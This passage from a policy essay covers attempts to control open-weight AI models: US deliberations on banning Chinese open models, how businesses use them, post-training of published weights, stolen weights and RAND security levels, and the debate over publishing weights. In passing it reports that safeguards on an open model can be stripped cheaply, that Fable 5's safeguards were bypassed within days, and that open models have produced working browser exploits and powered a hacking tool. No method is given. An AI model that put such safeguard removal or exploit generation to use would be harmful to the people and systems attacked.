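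Legal liability could reach large companies much faster, but the American government has so far been reluctant to use it against open models. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that officials had considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations subject to trade restrictions. The list mainly restricts what others may supply to the companies on it, so the claim that listing these developers would block unlicensed American access to their technology is doubtful. Zhipu was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI, an American group, still tested the model in October.

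According to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026), the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models in August, despite objections from Nvidia and other technology companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the White House had neither imposed a ban nor added developers to the list over distillation.

### Stopping commercial use

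The House investigation gives an idea of how a ban might affect ordinary businesses. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and its assistant, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each.

Officials could order such companies to stop, and most would probably obey, because they have a lot to lose and employees who might report them. Finding all the users would be harder. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a Moonshot model, which became public only after an independent developer recognised it. The chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract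 work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

The chairmen compare the models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace, and warn that removing the models could take years. DoorDash's evidence suggests that most companies could do it faster. The company expected to need six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Public agencies and utilities might be slower.

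Companies could switch so fast because other models would do the same work. Having substitutes available helps a government that wants to remove only Chinese models, but not one that wants to stop businesses from using AI.

### Stopping further development

A halt could be more effective at preventing new large models than changes to existing ones. Moonshot, for example, made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving much more post-training to Kimi K3, which it had released in July, instead of training a new model from scratch. K3 was 95 days behind the hosted models at its release, while K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. In principle, another company with enough compute could have done similar work on K3's published weights.

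Other developers already build on published models in this way. According to Wallstreetcn, most American open-weight models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were modified or converted Chinese models. An order to the owners of large data centres could stop the most expensive post-training, but not small adjustments on a rented server or a home computer. The House committees say that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model would take only a few thousand dollars of compute.

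### Stopping a determined holder

Someone who already has the weights and enough hardware doesn't depend on any of the control points in the table. The House committees found a Chinese military project that called for models from four developers to run on a network cut off from the internet. An American order to Hugging Face, a cloud company or a bank would not affect that network. A criminal group with one server would be weaker than an army but could be just as hard to reach remotely.

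Police could seize the server if they found it, perhaps by tracing an attack to it or through a tip from a supplier or a member of the group. But the group may have another copy of the file on a portable drive that costs less than $100. In such cases, the authorities would often do better to protect the likely targets than to search for every copy.

### Stolen weights

Theft can turn a hosted model into one that its developer cannot stop. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, define five levels of security by the attackers a company should be able to keep out:

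1. Amateurs.
2. Professional criminals looking for easy targets.
3. Organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
4. Ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers.
5. Those hackers' highest-priority operations.

When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that targeted the company specifically. That is close to RAND's third security level, though with weaker protection against insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend protection for models with dangerous abilities, but does not state what level the company has achieved. Both companies may have improved their security since then.

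In 2025, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. A 500-gigabyte file takes about 67 minutes to copy at a gigabit per second. At a hundredth of that speed it takes more than four and a half days, which gives security staff more time to notice the copying.

A stolen copy might not spread as the LLaMA files did. A foreign intelligence service would have good reason to keep it secret. There might then be only one holder, but the developer might not know who it was, or even that the file had been stolen. Developers also have to guard against distillation, which doesn't require stealing a file. Anthropic reported industrial-scale distillation attempts in October 2026. According to Zhou, it responded by preventing users from altering a model's record of earlier conversation.

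### The dispute over publishing weights

Supporters value open weights partly because nobody can withdraw them. A business with its own copy of a model could keep working through a suspension like Fable 5's. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* adds that users can inspect and modify the model and keep their data private.

Critics reply that these users still depend on the developer for the next version. The House committees note that some new licences make large commercial users negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. But these users depend on the developer less than hosted customers do, because their old copy keeps working while they look for another supplier.

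Published weights also help outside researchers, who can study a model's internal calculations and repeat experiments knowing that the developer has not changed the model. A developer could instead give approved researchers access on its own servers, which avoids a leak like LLaMA's but lets the company decide who may study its product. Developers who publish weights may still leave out other information, and Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases came with all the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

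The two sides also disagree about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. A hospital or small software company can use an open model to check its own systems for flaws without sending private code to a supplier or running into a hosted model's filters. Attackers can use the same model. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. According to the House committees, an attacker who broke into several South Korean financial institutions in autumn 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

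Defenders can respond by delivering fixes faster, and they can use hosted models that are six to seven months ahead of open ones at hacking. That lead is most useful to organisations that update quickly. A factory or hospital that takes a year to install a fix could still be vulnerable when attackers get an open model of similar ability.

The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. Supporters reply that a new model adds little risk if people can already download a similar one. Amazon released Ergo four weeks after a stronger Kimi model, so withholding Ergo would have done little to limit the abilities available to attackers. This reply is much less convincing for the first open-weight model with a new and dangerous ability. Even when each release adds little, many small improvements can add up to a large one.

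A developer can reduce the risk by hosting a model for longer before it publishes the weights. Researchers found the disputed way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch, but other problems may take months to appear. Moonshot's twelve days of hosting left little time to find them.
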